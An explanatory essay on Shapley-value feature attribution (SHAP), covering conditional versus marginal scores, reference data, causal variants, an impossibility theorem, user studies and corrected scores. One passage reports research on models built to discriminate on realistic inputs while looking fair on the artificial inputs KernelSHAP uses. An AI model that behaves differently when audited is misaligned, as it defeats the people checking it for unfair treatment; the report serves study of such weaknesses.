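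Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores fail to add up across models, which would be a problem for a forest that averages many trees. The cause is again the list of features. In their example, one model outputs y², another outputs x, and both are scored at the rare input (5, 5). They treat y as the only feature of the first model and x as the only feature of the second, so y scores 22.5 in the first and 0 in the second, but 13.25 in the combined model. If all three calculations include both features, y scores 11.25 and 2 in the separate models, which add up to 13.25. So conditional scores are additive as long as the list of features stays the same.

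The conditional distributions are also hard to estimate. With d features, the exact calculation needs one for each of the 2^d feature sets S. They can be estimated from the training examples that match the instance on the features in S. However, if every measurement in the instance is unique in the data, fixing any one feature leaves only the instance. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would produce this tie among all ten features. They also consider averaging over examples that are close to the instance, but the scores then depend on how "close" is defined, and they found no clear way to choose a definition.

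### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal scores give no credit to features the model ignores, because replacing their values never changes the output. But the scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that cannot occur. In the copy example, the calculation includes the input (1, 0), although x1 and x2 are always equal in the data.

Consider the models

output = x1 + c(x1 − x2),

where c can be any number. They all give the same output for every input that can occur, because x1 − x2 is then zero. Their marginal scores for the instance (1, 1) are (1 + c)/2 for x1 and −c/2 for x2:

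| c | Model | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1 | x2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| −2 | 2x2 − x1 | −1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4x1 − 3x2 | 2 | −3/2 |

No test on real data could distinguish these models, yet their feature rankings differ. The conditional scores are 1/4 for each of the two features in every model.

In a more realistic case from Kumar and colleagues, a data scientist adds a third feature that is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from the data will almost always produce an input that breaks this relationship. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them are weak evidence of what it learned from the data, but those outputs still affect the scores.

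Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal scores a "catch-22" and advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

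### Explaining the program or the data

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal score is the right one, which would make the SHAP tool's shortcut correct and the definition it approximated wrong. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the program. Raising a person's income may change their savings, but one can change the income entry in the program while leaving the savings entry alone. To learn how the program responds to its inputs, we should therefore set the entries in S and let the others vary as they normally would, which gives the marginal average.

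They support this with experiments on linear models. In one, they repeatedly picked four features at random from smartphone data on human activity and fitted a model that predicted one from the other three. They took a feature's correct score to be its weight times its value's distance from the average. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal estimates were closer to this standard than the conditional ones. But for a linear model, the marginal score equals this standard by definition, so the experiment could hardly have favoured the conditional score. It shows how far apart the two scores can be in practice, while the case for the marginal score depends on the causal argument.

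That argument is convincing for someone who wants to know which inputs a program uses, but less so for someone who wants to use the program to learn about the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Lundberg and Lee, with Hugh Chen and Joseph Janizek, argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on whether the scores need to be faithful to the model or to the data. On this view, the copy's conditional score of 1/4 correctly measures how informative x2 is about the output, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the model uses x2.

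Fairness audits can involve both direct and indirect influence. A lender might never look at an applicant's race but use neighbourhood as a stand-in for it. Kumar and colleagues note that a score for indirect influence can help expose such proxies. If x2 in the copy example is a protected attribute and x1 is its proxy, the attribute's conditional score is 1/4 and its marginal score is 0.

One can also look for proxies without giving credit to features the model doesn't use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the features' scores. In the copy example, this would work perfectly with marginal scores, because x1 scores +1/2 for one group and −1/2 for the other. The test can't show whether the use of x1 is justified, since any feature that the model uses and that differs between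 groups can reveal the attribute.

### Choosing the reference data

Even with independent features, the ranking depends on the reference data. Suppose the output is 2x1 + x2 and the instance is (5, 5), so the prediction is 15. Weight times distance from the average again gives the marginal scores:

| Average of x1 and x2 in the reference data | Average output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
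| 4 and 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The order reverses even though the model and the instance are the same. The instance stands out for x2 compared with the first group, and for x1 compared with the second. Both rankings are correct, but each is relative to a different group. If a ranking is published without its reference data, readers can't tell which comparison it reflects.

The reference data can consist of a single input, which Sundararajan and Najmi call a baseline. Then v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the instance's values and the others have the baseline's. In the original loan example, the approved applicant has sufficient income, collateral and a guarantor. If the baseline is a refused applicant with sufficient income but no collateral or guarantor, income scores 0 and the other two features score 1/2 each. If the baseline is a refused applicant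 with only collateral, income scores 1 and the other two score 0. The marginal score is the average of these single-baseline scores over the reference data. Averaging over all eight possible applicants gives the scores calculated earlier, 11/24 for income and 1/12 each for collateral and guarantor.

Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. For example, a bank could explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone of the same age, so that age scores zero and scores go only to things the applicant can change. They prove that their baseline version is the only method with a particular set of desirable properties, including a score of zero for features the model doesn't use and scores that don't depend on the units of measurement. But the proof takes the baseline as given, and they acknowledge that choosing one is an extra burden. When no choice is compelling,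 they suggest averaging over several baselines.

When several features are missing together, one must also choose whether to draw all their values from the same person in the reference data or each value from a different person. Drawing from different people can create impossible inputs even before any feature is fixed. Suppose the output is x1 × x2 and, as in the copy example, x2 always equals x1. The average output is 1/2 if both values come from the same person, but 1/4 if they come from different people. The scores for the instance (1, 1), where the output is 1, must therefore add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

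*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices matter to users. It compared eight versions of the scores on five data sets about health, credit, income and fraud. The two marginal versions, which differ in whether missing values come from one person or several, agreed closely. Scores based on an all-zero baseline agreed with neither. Then 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they saw the case with one version of the scores or with no explanation.

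No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but some made people more confident. With conditional scores, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times the odds without an explanation. Reviewers also found explanations with the all-zero baseline more confusing than average, but not explanations that used the average input as the baseline.

The result for conditional scores needs some caution. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used neural networks to approximate the scores to save time. The network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation about 80% of the time for marginal scores, but only 63% for conditional scores. Reviewers in the conditional group therefore often saw a different top feature than the slower calculation would have given.

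### Causal and asymmetric scores

Some researchers try to settle the matter by adding information about what causes what. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define v(S) as the output one should expect after setting the features in S to the instance's values in the real world:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The "do" means that somebody sets the features instead of observing them. Setting a feature also changes any features it affects, but not its own causes. Janzing and colleagues, by contrast, set only the program's inputs.

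*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) keeps conditional averages but counts only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. A cause therefore gets credit for what it does through later features.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the differences with bicycle rentals. Suppose a model predicts 100 more rentals for every degree above the yearly average of 10°C and ignores the season. The average is 4°C in winter and 11°C in autumn. The scores for season and temperature, in that order, are:

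| Version | Winter day, 13°C | Autumn day, 13°C | Winter day, 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, +300 | 0, +300 | 0, −600 |
| Causal | −300, +600 | +50, +250 | −300, −300 |
| Asymmetric | −600, +900 | +100, +200 | −600, 0 |

The marginal scores are the same for both days at 13°C, although that temperature is unusually warm for winter and fairly normal for autumn. For the winter day at 4°C, marginal scores give all the credit to temperature, asymmetric scores give it all to season, and causal scores split it equally between the two.

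In this example, the conditional scores equal the causal ones because the season affects the temperature. If the model instead predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature, temperature still gets a nonzero conditional score because it helps to predict the season, but its causal score is zero because warming the air would not change the season. The two kinds of score also differ if two features are correlated only because of a common cause. Obesity and sleep apnoea might share a genetic cause, or each might make the other worse, and the causal scores depend on which is true. The data can look identical in both cases, so an analyst needs outside knowledge to choose.

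Asymmetric scores require somewhat less knowledge, because they need only a partial order of causes and effects. However, they can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence, and they give credit to the feature the model doesn't read in both cases. They also depend on the assumed order even when the features are independent. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two coin tosses is heads. When the output is 1, each toss normally scores 1/4. Assuming that the first toss comes before the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2, although the first toss doesn't influence the second.

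In the copy example, the assumed direction of causation determines which feature gets the credit. If x1 causes x2, the asymmetric scores are 1/2 and 0. If x2 causes x1, they are 0 and 1/2, so the only feature the model uses scores zero. That result makes sense for tracing the output back to its root cause, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that asymmetric scores would solve the problem of redundant features. They write that if the second collateral column is known to derive from the first, it scores zero and the other features' scores stay the same. The copy does score zero, but the other scores can still change. Of the three orders that put the first collateral column before its copy, only one puts income before collateral. If the three orders have equal weight, income scores 5/12 and collateral 1/3, instead of 3/8 each.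 The scores would stay the same if income and collateral did not interact.

Causal knowledge can make the calculation easier. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies data in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. For such data, exact conditional SHAP scores are intractable even for some models that use a single feature, but asymmetric scores take only polynomial time for decision trees. Asymmetric scores use only feature orderings in which the common cause comes first. Once its value is known, the other features are independent, so the fast methods for independent features apply.

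For more complicated causal trees, Companeetz and colleagues group the orders that put the same features ahead of the one being scored. A tree with l end points and depth h has at most h^l + 1 such groups, so the method works best when causal chains are short and have few branches. They warn that a diagram can describe the correlations in a data set correctly and still get the causes wrong. An analyst who treats such a diagram as causal without checking may compute the asymmetric scores quickly and exactly, but for the wrong causal order.

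## What readers can infer from a ranking, and what they do infer

A ranking can mislead even when the features are independent, the scores are exact and nobody disputes the reference data. Take a model with one feature, x, which is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The output is 1 − |2x − 1|, so it climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The average output is 1/2. Since there is only one feature, its score is the output minus 1/2:

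| x | Output | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | output rises |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.3 | output rises |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.3 | output falls |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | output falls |

The score is the same at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, but a small increase in x raises the output at one and lowers it at the other. A reader who takes a positive score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output will be right for exactly half of all values of x.

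A more careful reader would also consider whether the value is high or low. At x = 0.4, she would reason that x is below average and has a positive score, so lowering x should raise the output further, but the output falls. Her reasoning works only when x is below 1/4 or above 3/4, so it is also right half of the time. It would always be right for a linear model, where an applicant with below-average income and a negative score for income could safely conclude that earning more would help. But a reader can't tell from the scores whether the model is linear.

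The score of +0.3 does justify the narrower conclusion that replacing x with a random value from the reference data would lower the output by 0.3 on average. Marginal scores in a model with many features justify the same kind of conclusion if the model adds up one term per feature, but not if features interact. For example, replacing the approved loan applicant's collateral with a random value would not change the output, because her guarantor would still secure the loan. Collateral nevertheless scores 1/12 because the score includes situations in which the guarantor is unknown, even though the bank knows about the guarantor.

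A ranking is an equally poor guide to what to change. The applicant with too little income, no collateral and no guarantor has scores of −5/24 for income and −1/12 for each of the others. Income ranks first, but if she found a better-paid job and changed nothing else, the bank would still refuse her. For the applicant who has sufficient income but no collateral or guarantor, collateral scores −7/24, and obtaining it would reverse the refusal. The scores for these two changes are nearly the same, although only the second would change the bank's decision.

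### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many kinds of model, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to avoid these mistakes.

Their theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, which is the efficiency axiom under another name. For a model with a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, as in the table above. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the instance.

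The theorem also needs a sufficiently flexible family of models. The family must contain models that behave differently near the instance and whose outputs further away can compensate for the difference, so some of the reference data must lie outside the instance's neighbourhood. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calls such families "moderately rich" and notes that neural networks easily qualify. Linear models do not, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. For example, if a linear model with an average input of 0.5 gives a score of +0.3 at x = 0.4, its slope must be −3.

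Suppose a reader uses some rule to decide from the scores whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it returns yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it returns no when the true answer is no. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both pairs add up to 1, which is what "random guessing" means in the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule, the lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity over the models in the family add up to at most 1.

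The idea of the proof is to find two models that have the same scores but behave in opposite ways. For example, let x again be equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and let the output be

- 0.8 + k(x − 0.4) if x is between 0.3 and 0.5
- 0.425 everywhere else.

At x = 0.4 the output is 0.8 and the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.5, whatever k is, because the part that depends on k is zero at 0.4 and averages to zero overall. So the score at 0.4 is always +0.3. But as x increases near 0.4, the output rises if k = 1, falls if k = −1, and stays constant if k = 0. (One can replace the jumps at 0.3 and 0.5 with steep slopes and adjust the other outputs to keep the average at 0.5.) If a rule gives the answer "it rises" with probability p when the score is +0.3, it is right with probability p for k = 1 and 1 − p for k = −1, and these add up to 1 for any p.

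With more features, the model can be a sum of such terms, one for each feature. Marginal SHAP scores are linear in the model, so each feature's score depends only on its own term. The effect of every feature near the instance can then reverse without changing the prediction, the scores or the ranking. Conditional SHAP scores can give a feature credit for a term that does not contain it, so for them the construction works only if the features are independent.

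The theorem applies to more than the direction of an effect. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the make of scanner, that happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. The score would be the same whether the model does not rely on the feature at all near the instance (k = 0) or relies on it strongly there (a large k). The theorem also covers recourse, or finding a change that would give somebody a better outcome.

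### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes the worst case. SHAP scores may still do better than guessing for a typical trained network, because its outputs near the instance may be related to its outputs far away in ways that make the scores informative. But errors can also be common. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* analyses a simple family of models in which the sign of a score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, and in the one-feature model above it does so half of the time. How often a reader of real rankings would go wrong depends on the model and the question.

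*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that assign credit to groups of features, criticises the theorem for assuming complex functions made of many linear pieces. This criticism seems too strong. The function 1 − |2x − 1| has only two linear pieces, and 2 − 3x has one. Both equal 0.8 at x = 0.4 and average 1/2, so their scores there are both +0.3, although the first function is rising and the second is falling. *Sum-of-Parts* also objects that the theorem is purely negative and leaves it unclear what to do instead.

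Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. They tested attribution methods on eight data sets and conclude that, for a well-defined question, running the model many times can outperform many of the more complex methods. In the one-feature model, two runs are enough to show that the output rises at x = 0.4, from 0.80 there to 0.82 at x = 0.41. To check whether any input in a neighbourhood gives a lower output, one can run the model on inputs drawn at random from that neighbourhood. If at least a tenth of the inputs there give a lower output, 44 draws have at least a 99% chance of including one. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,500 draws it took to estimate a score to within 0.083 in the college example.

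Direct tests take more work when several features have to change together. For the applicant who lacks all three requirements, changing any one feature fails, so one has to try pairs. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. One could still use a SHAP ranking to choose which sets to try first. That would do no harm here, because one would check each set against the model before relying on it.

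### Trust and preference

The mathematics determines which conclusions are safe, but people may draw others. In 2020, researchers observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. One tool was the SHAP software, and the other displayed models simple enough to read directly. The researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few participants could accurately describe the tools' charts. Over-trust therefore doesn't seem to be unique to SHAP.

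In many later studies, researchers ask people, often clinicians, what they think of the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model's prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The study did not measure whether the reports improved the cardiologists' diagnoses.

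*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with cardiovascular professionals, helps show where such trust comes from. The participants strongly supported SHAP, and many felt that its explanations agreed with their clinical experience. One said they would also have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most relevant feature. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, although most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation.

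Agreement with a doctor's expectations is weak evidence that a ranking describes the model correctly. NT-proBNP could matter a great deal in heart disease and still not determine this model's prediction for this patient. If a model relies on a spurious feature, a correct ranking should look wrong to a doctor. If clinicians trust the rankings they find plausible, they will miss a misleading ranking whenever its mistakes fit what they already believe.

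Preferences may have more to do with presentation than with content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change, in experiments with medical students and members of the public. Participants trusted the occlusion explanations more and felt they understood them better. But when the comparison took account of format, occlusion kept an advantage only where its explanations were in text and SHAP's were in charts, so people may have just preferred text. Occlusion is also the kind of method that fails on the "1 OR 1" example. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* collected ten clinicians' opinions on SHAP and two alternatives for predicting whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Such comparisons can help a designer choose a display, but they cannot show which explanation is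 more accurate.

### Accuracy, confidence and time

Studies that measure decisions are more informative, as long as they separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians, half of them lung-cancer specialists, each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer. They judged whether the disease would be controlled, first without help and then with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65, or about 16 more correct answers out of 200. Sensitivity (the share of patients with disease control whom the physicians identified) rose from 0.72 to 0.87, while specificity fell slightly.

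This is the most favourable result for SHAP among the studies described here, but much or all of the gain could have come from the model's predictions. If the model was more accurate than the physicians, a physician who ignored the SHAP chart and moved towards the prediction would also have improved. The physicians also had a second look at each case, which could have helped. Measuring SHAP's contribution would require a comparison group that saw the prediction alone.

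In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed patients with advice from an AI model. One group also saw figures on the model's performance, another saw how much each feature contributed, and a third saw examples. All three groups had an average sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.62, far above the 0.10 of participants using a conventional clinical prediction rule. Feature contributions, the type of explanation that SHAP provides, had no visible advantage in sensitivity over plain performance figures.

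Readers can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), nine senior and seven junior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics tested a system that displays feature importance. Their confidence increased significantly, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate and took about as long as before. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The clinicians rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7 on average, and trust could grow when the important features matched known disease mechanisms. The senior clinicians checked the system's reasoning more actively than the junior ones.

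The most careful of these comparisons for SHAP is the April 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which compared eight versions of the scores. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute scores, and short sentences built from them, like those firms use to meet legal duties to give reasons. The layout was the same for every version, so differences between versions should come from the scores. Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

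No version reliably improved accuracy, but this does not show that the effect was zero. With marginal scores, the version that KernelSHAP estimates, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 times the odds without an explanation. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with either substantial harm or a small benefit. The typical review with an explanation took 0% to 16% longer than one without, depending on the version.

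According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the detailed results vary by type of score. Conditional scores raised confidence, and so did two other types. The odds of reporting higher confidence rose by 55% with scores that compare the case with the nearest inputs having a different outcome, and by 49% with scores that use the average input as the baseline. With marginal scores the odds rose by 11%, which is well within the margin of error. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues are right to warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, but the warning applies more to some types of score than to others.

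Decisions also got much worse as the error in the model's score grew. Participants may have followed the model when it was wrong, or the cases it scored badly may have been hard for people too. Either way, explanations did not reliably prevent bad decisions. The audit can't show whether wrong rankings caused any of the mistakes, because none of the eight versions was deliberately wrong and they answer somewhat different questions.

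### Experiments with wrong explanations

To isolate the harm from a wrong explanation, a study has to vary only how correct the explanation is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 200 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw an irregular curve and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Each curve contained either a small peak, which meant class A, or a small valley, which meant class B, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. Coloured highlighting showed which part of the curve had supposedly determined the AI's answer.

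There was no actual AI. Baer and colleagues generated the curves and fixed the classes themselves, so they knew exactly where the highlighting should be. For some groups they shifted it sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more without it:

| Highlighting in the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
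|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with fully correct highlighting, accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower when 70% of the highlighting was correct and 16.5 points lower when 55% was. Both differences are statistically clear, but the result for 85% is inconclusive. With fully correct highlighting, some participants learned the rule and others stayed near chance. In the two groups with the worst highlighting, hardly anyone learned it, and no participant predicted more than 75% of the curves correctly.

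Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. In the other groups, people who rated the explanations highly had learned no more about the AI than people who rated them poorly. If people cannot tell when an explanation has misled them, their satisfaction is weak evidence of its quality, which is further reason to distrust studies that measure only how much clinicians like SHAP.

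The experiment gives good evidence that wrong explanations can prevent people from understanding a model, but weaker evidence about SHAP rankings. Highlighting that is shifted sideways still falls near the right place, whereas a ranking of separate features can put the deciding feature last. Participants also had no knowledge of their own to rely on, unlike a doctor or a loan officer. Their task was to predict what the AI would do, which is different from making a good decision with its help.

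Baer and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which the explanations were clearly right or wrong. In one, people identified birds with the help of an AI, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. In another, people classified architectural styles, and incorrect explanations made them perform worse both with the AI and afterwards without it. These studies do measure decisions, but none used SHAP scores, and Baer and colleagues point out that people may have done worse because they trusted the AI differently, not because they misunderstood it.

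*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a test closer to medical practice, in which clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. Experts removed any combination that could plausibly occur, which makes the faults easier to notice than those of a wrong ranking that looks sensible. The outcome measure also combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a worse result could mean only that the false explanations made clinicians less sure of a correct dose.

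Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, introduced a different kind of fault by swapping the labels of two features in housing data, longitude (important) and the number of households (unimportant). A house's latitude then seemed to matter but its longitude did not. Participants examined the original and altered data with SHAP and with LIME, a method that approximates the model near the instance with a simpler one, and judged whether the system worked as intended. The study tests whether people notice a mislabelled ranking, but not how much harm it does when they miss it.

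None of these studies compares the decisions people make about the same prediction when the SHAP ranking is right for their question and when it is wrong. The two college trees would make this comparison easy, because the feature that determines the honours student's prediction ranks first in one tree and last in the other. Researchers could show half of the participants the first tree's scores and the other half the second's, then ask everyone which single fact about the student would have to change to alter the prediction. The correct answer is the same for both trees, so a difference between the groups' answers would measure the harm done by the ranking.

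## Scores built to respect relevance

In both college trees, honours status alone determines the honours student's prediction, yet SHAP scores rank it last in one tree and first in the other. One could conclude that Shapley values are the wrong tool for the job. Marques-Silva disagreed in his July 2026 talk, where he defended Shapley's theory and blamed the characteristic function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* therefore keeps the Shapley formula and proposes a characteristic function with only two values:

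v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

Létoffé and colleagues call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores. Under this rule, a feature gets credit only when it completes a guarantee, so its corrected score is the share of all orders in which it does. Unless the model gives the same output for every input, exactly one feature completes the guarantee in each order, so the scores add up to 1.

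For the approved loan applicant, income guarantees approval together with either collateral or a guarantor. There are six orders. If income comes first, the next feature completes the guarantee, which is collateral in one order and the guarantor in another. In the remaining four orders income comes second or third and completes the guarantee itself. The corrected scores are therefore 4/6 for income and 1/6 for each of the others. The same method gives these results for earlier examples:

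| Prediction | Features | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approved, all requirements met | income, collateral, guarantor | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Loan refused, only income insufficient | income, collateral, guarantor | −11/24, 1/24, 1/24 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two-feature regression tree | x1, x2 | 0, a | 1, 0 |
| First college tree | honours, household, field | 0, 0.083, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
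| Silent alarm | switch, each of three sensors | 0.17, −0.12 | 0, 1/3 |
| Three groups of three features | feature 5, features 4 and 6, each of the rest | −0.281, 0.076, −0.034 | 0.643, 0, 0.060 |

### What the new function has to satisfy

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets three main requirements for a characteristic function:

- A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. Fixing more features never destroys a guarantee, so a feature adds either 0 or 1 to any set and never −1. No effects can cancel, and the score is zero only if the feature never completes a guarantee, which is what "irrelevant" means.
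- The scores do not depend on the numbers that stand for the outputs. Renumbering the classes does not change which sets guarantee the prediction. Earlier, exchanging the numbers of two classes moved the deciding feature from last place to first. Its corrected score is 1 under both numberings.
- The scores also work for classes that are not numbers, such as the departments to which a company forwards its mail.

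Simply recoding outputs as same class or different class meets only the last two requirements, although it removed all 43 reversals that the SHAP tool produced on six small decision trees. Scores computed against a single baseline also fail the first requirement. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 is 1, and 2 × x2 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the deciding feature x1 scores 0 and the irrelevant feature x2 scores 1.

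For numerical predictions, the second requirement holds only if the threshold δ is zero. The proof assumes that outputs count as similar only when they are equal. With a positive threshold, stretching the output scale can push two outputs more than δ apart and so change which sets guarantee the prediction.

The paper's example shows how sensitive the corrected scores are to the threshold δ. It uses the two-feature regression tree with a = 1/4 and δ = 0.5. The output at (0, 1) is 3/2, exactly 0.5 from the prediction of 1, so it counts as similar under the paper's definition. Either feature alone then guarantees the prediction, and the corrected scores are 1/2 each. The scores of 1 and 0 require a δ below 0.5.

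### The link to voting power

Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of function in 1954 to measure power in committees. A coalition of voters is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it cannot. A voter's power is the share of orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The approved loan corresponds to a committee in which income has two votes, collateral and guarantor have one each, and a motion needs three. Collateral and guarantor together have a third of the power, although they hold half the votes.

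The Banzhaf index, another measure from the study of voting, counts sets instead of orders. A voter's score is the share of all possible sets of other voters whose outcome changes when that voter joins. For the approved applicant, income completes the guarantee for three of the four sets of other features, and collateral and guarantor each do so for one, so the Banzhaf scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The ranking is the same as before, but the scores add up to 5/4, so one can no longer read them as shares of a whole.

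### Size and direction

Corrected scores record whether a feature helps to guarantee a prediction, but not how much it changes the output. Take the earlier repayment model, in which sufficient income adds 30 points, collateral 10 and a guarantor 2. If each feature is present half of the time, the SHAP scores of an applicant with all three are 15, 5 and 1 points, in proportion to what each feature adds. The corrected scores depend on the threshold:

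| Threshold δ | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 points | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 11 points | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 15 points | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, all three features are necessary and tie, although income adds fifteen times as much as the guarantor. For a simple additive model like this one, the ordinary SHAP scores are more informative.

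The corrected scores are never negative, so they also don't indicate direction. The approved applicant's scores are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and guarantor. The applicant who has too little income, no collateral and no guarantor gets the same scores for her refusal, because her abductive explanations, {income} and {collateral, guarantor}, are the approved applicant's contrastive explanations. Yet changing income alone would reverse the approval but not the refusal. The corrected ranking is therefore no more reliable than the original one for deciding what to change.

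*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also defines a contrastive version, in which a set is worth 1 if changing its features can alter the prediction, and proves that it always gives each feature the same score as the original version. This holds even though the sets of features that answer "Why?" and "Why not?" can be quite different. If a feature completes the guarantee when features are fixed in some order, then freeing them in the reverse order makes the prediction changeable at that same feature. Each order has exactly one reverse, so the feature's share is the same in both versions.

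Corrected scores can also give a lot of credit to a feature that rarely affects the outcome. Suppose a bank approves everyone with sufficient income, except that a programming error refuses people from one of 100,000 equally likely postcodes. Guaranteeing an approval requires fixing both income and postcode, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2. The SHAP scores are about 0.5 for income and less than 0.00001 for the postcode. An engineer looking for errors might find the corrected score useful, but an applicant who asked why she got the loan would learn more from the SHAP scores.

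### Counting the adversarial examples

In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) themselves consider the two-valued function too coarse. It treats all sets that fail to guarantee the prediction alike, even if one rules out many more adversarial examples than another.

Their replacement, called AxFi, starts from the contrastive explanations. Each explanation Y gets a weight w, the number of inputs that alter the prediction by changing exactly the features in Y. Fixing any one feature in Y rules out all of those inputs. A set S is worth the total weight of the contrastive explanations with which it shares a feature, divided by the number n of contrastive explanations. The Shapley formula then splits each weight equally among the features in the explanation:

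score of feature j = (1/n) × Σ w/|Y|, summed over the contrastive explanations Y that contain j.

The Banzhaf version divides by 2^(|Y| − 1) instead of |Y|. The two versions give the same scores as long as no contrastive explanation has more than two features.

In Huang and colleagues' example, the contrastive explanations are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, with weights of 1, 4 and 2. The two-valued function gives each feature a score of 1/3. AxFi gives features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. Feature 3 ranks first because fixing it rules out six of the seven adversarial inputs.

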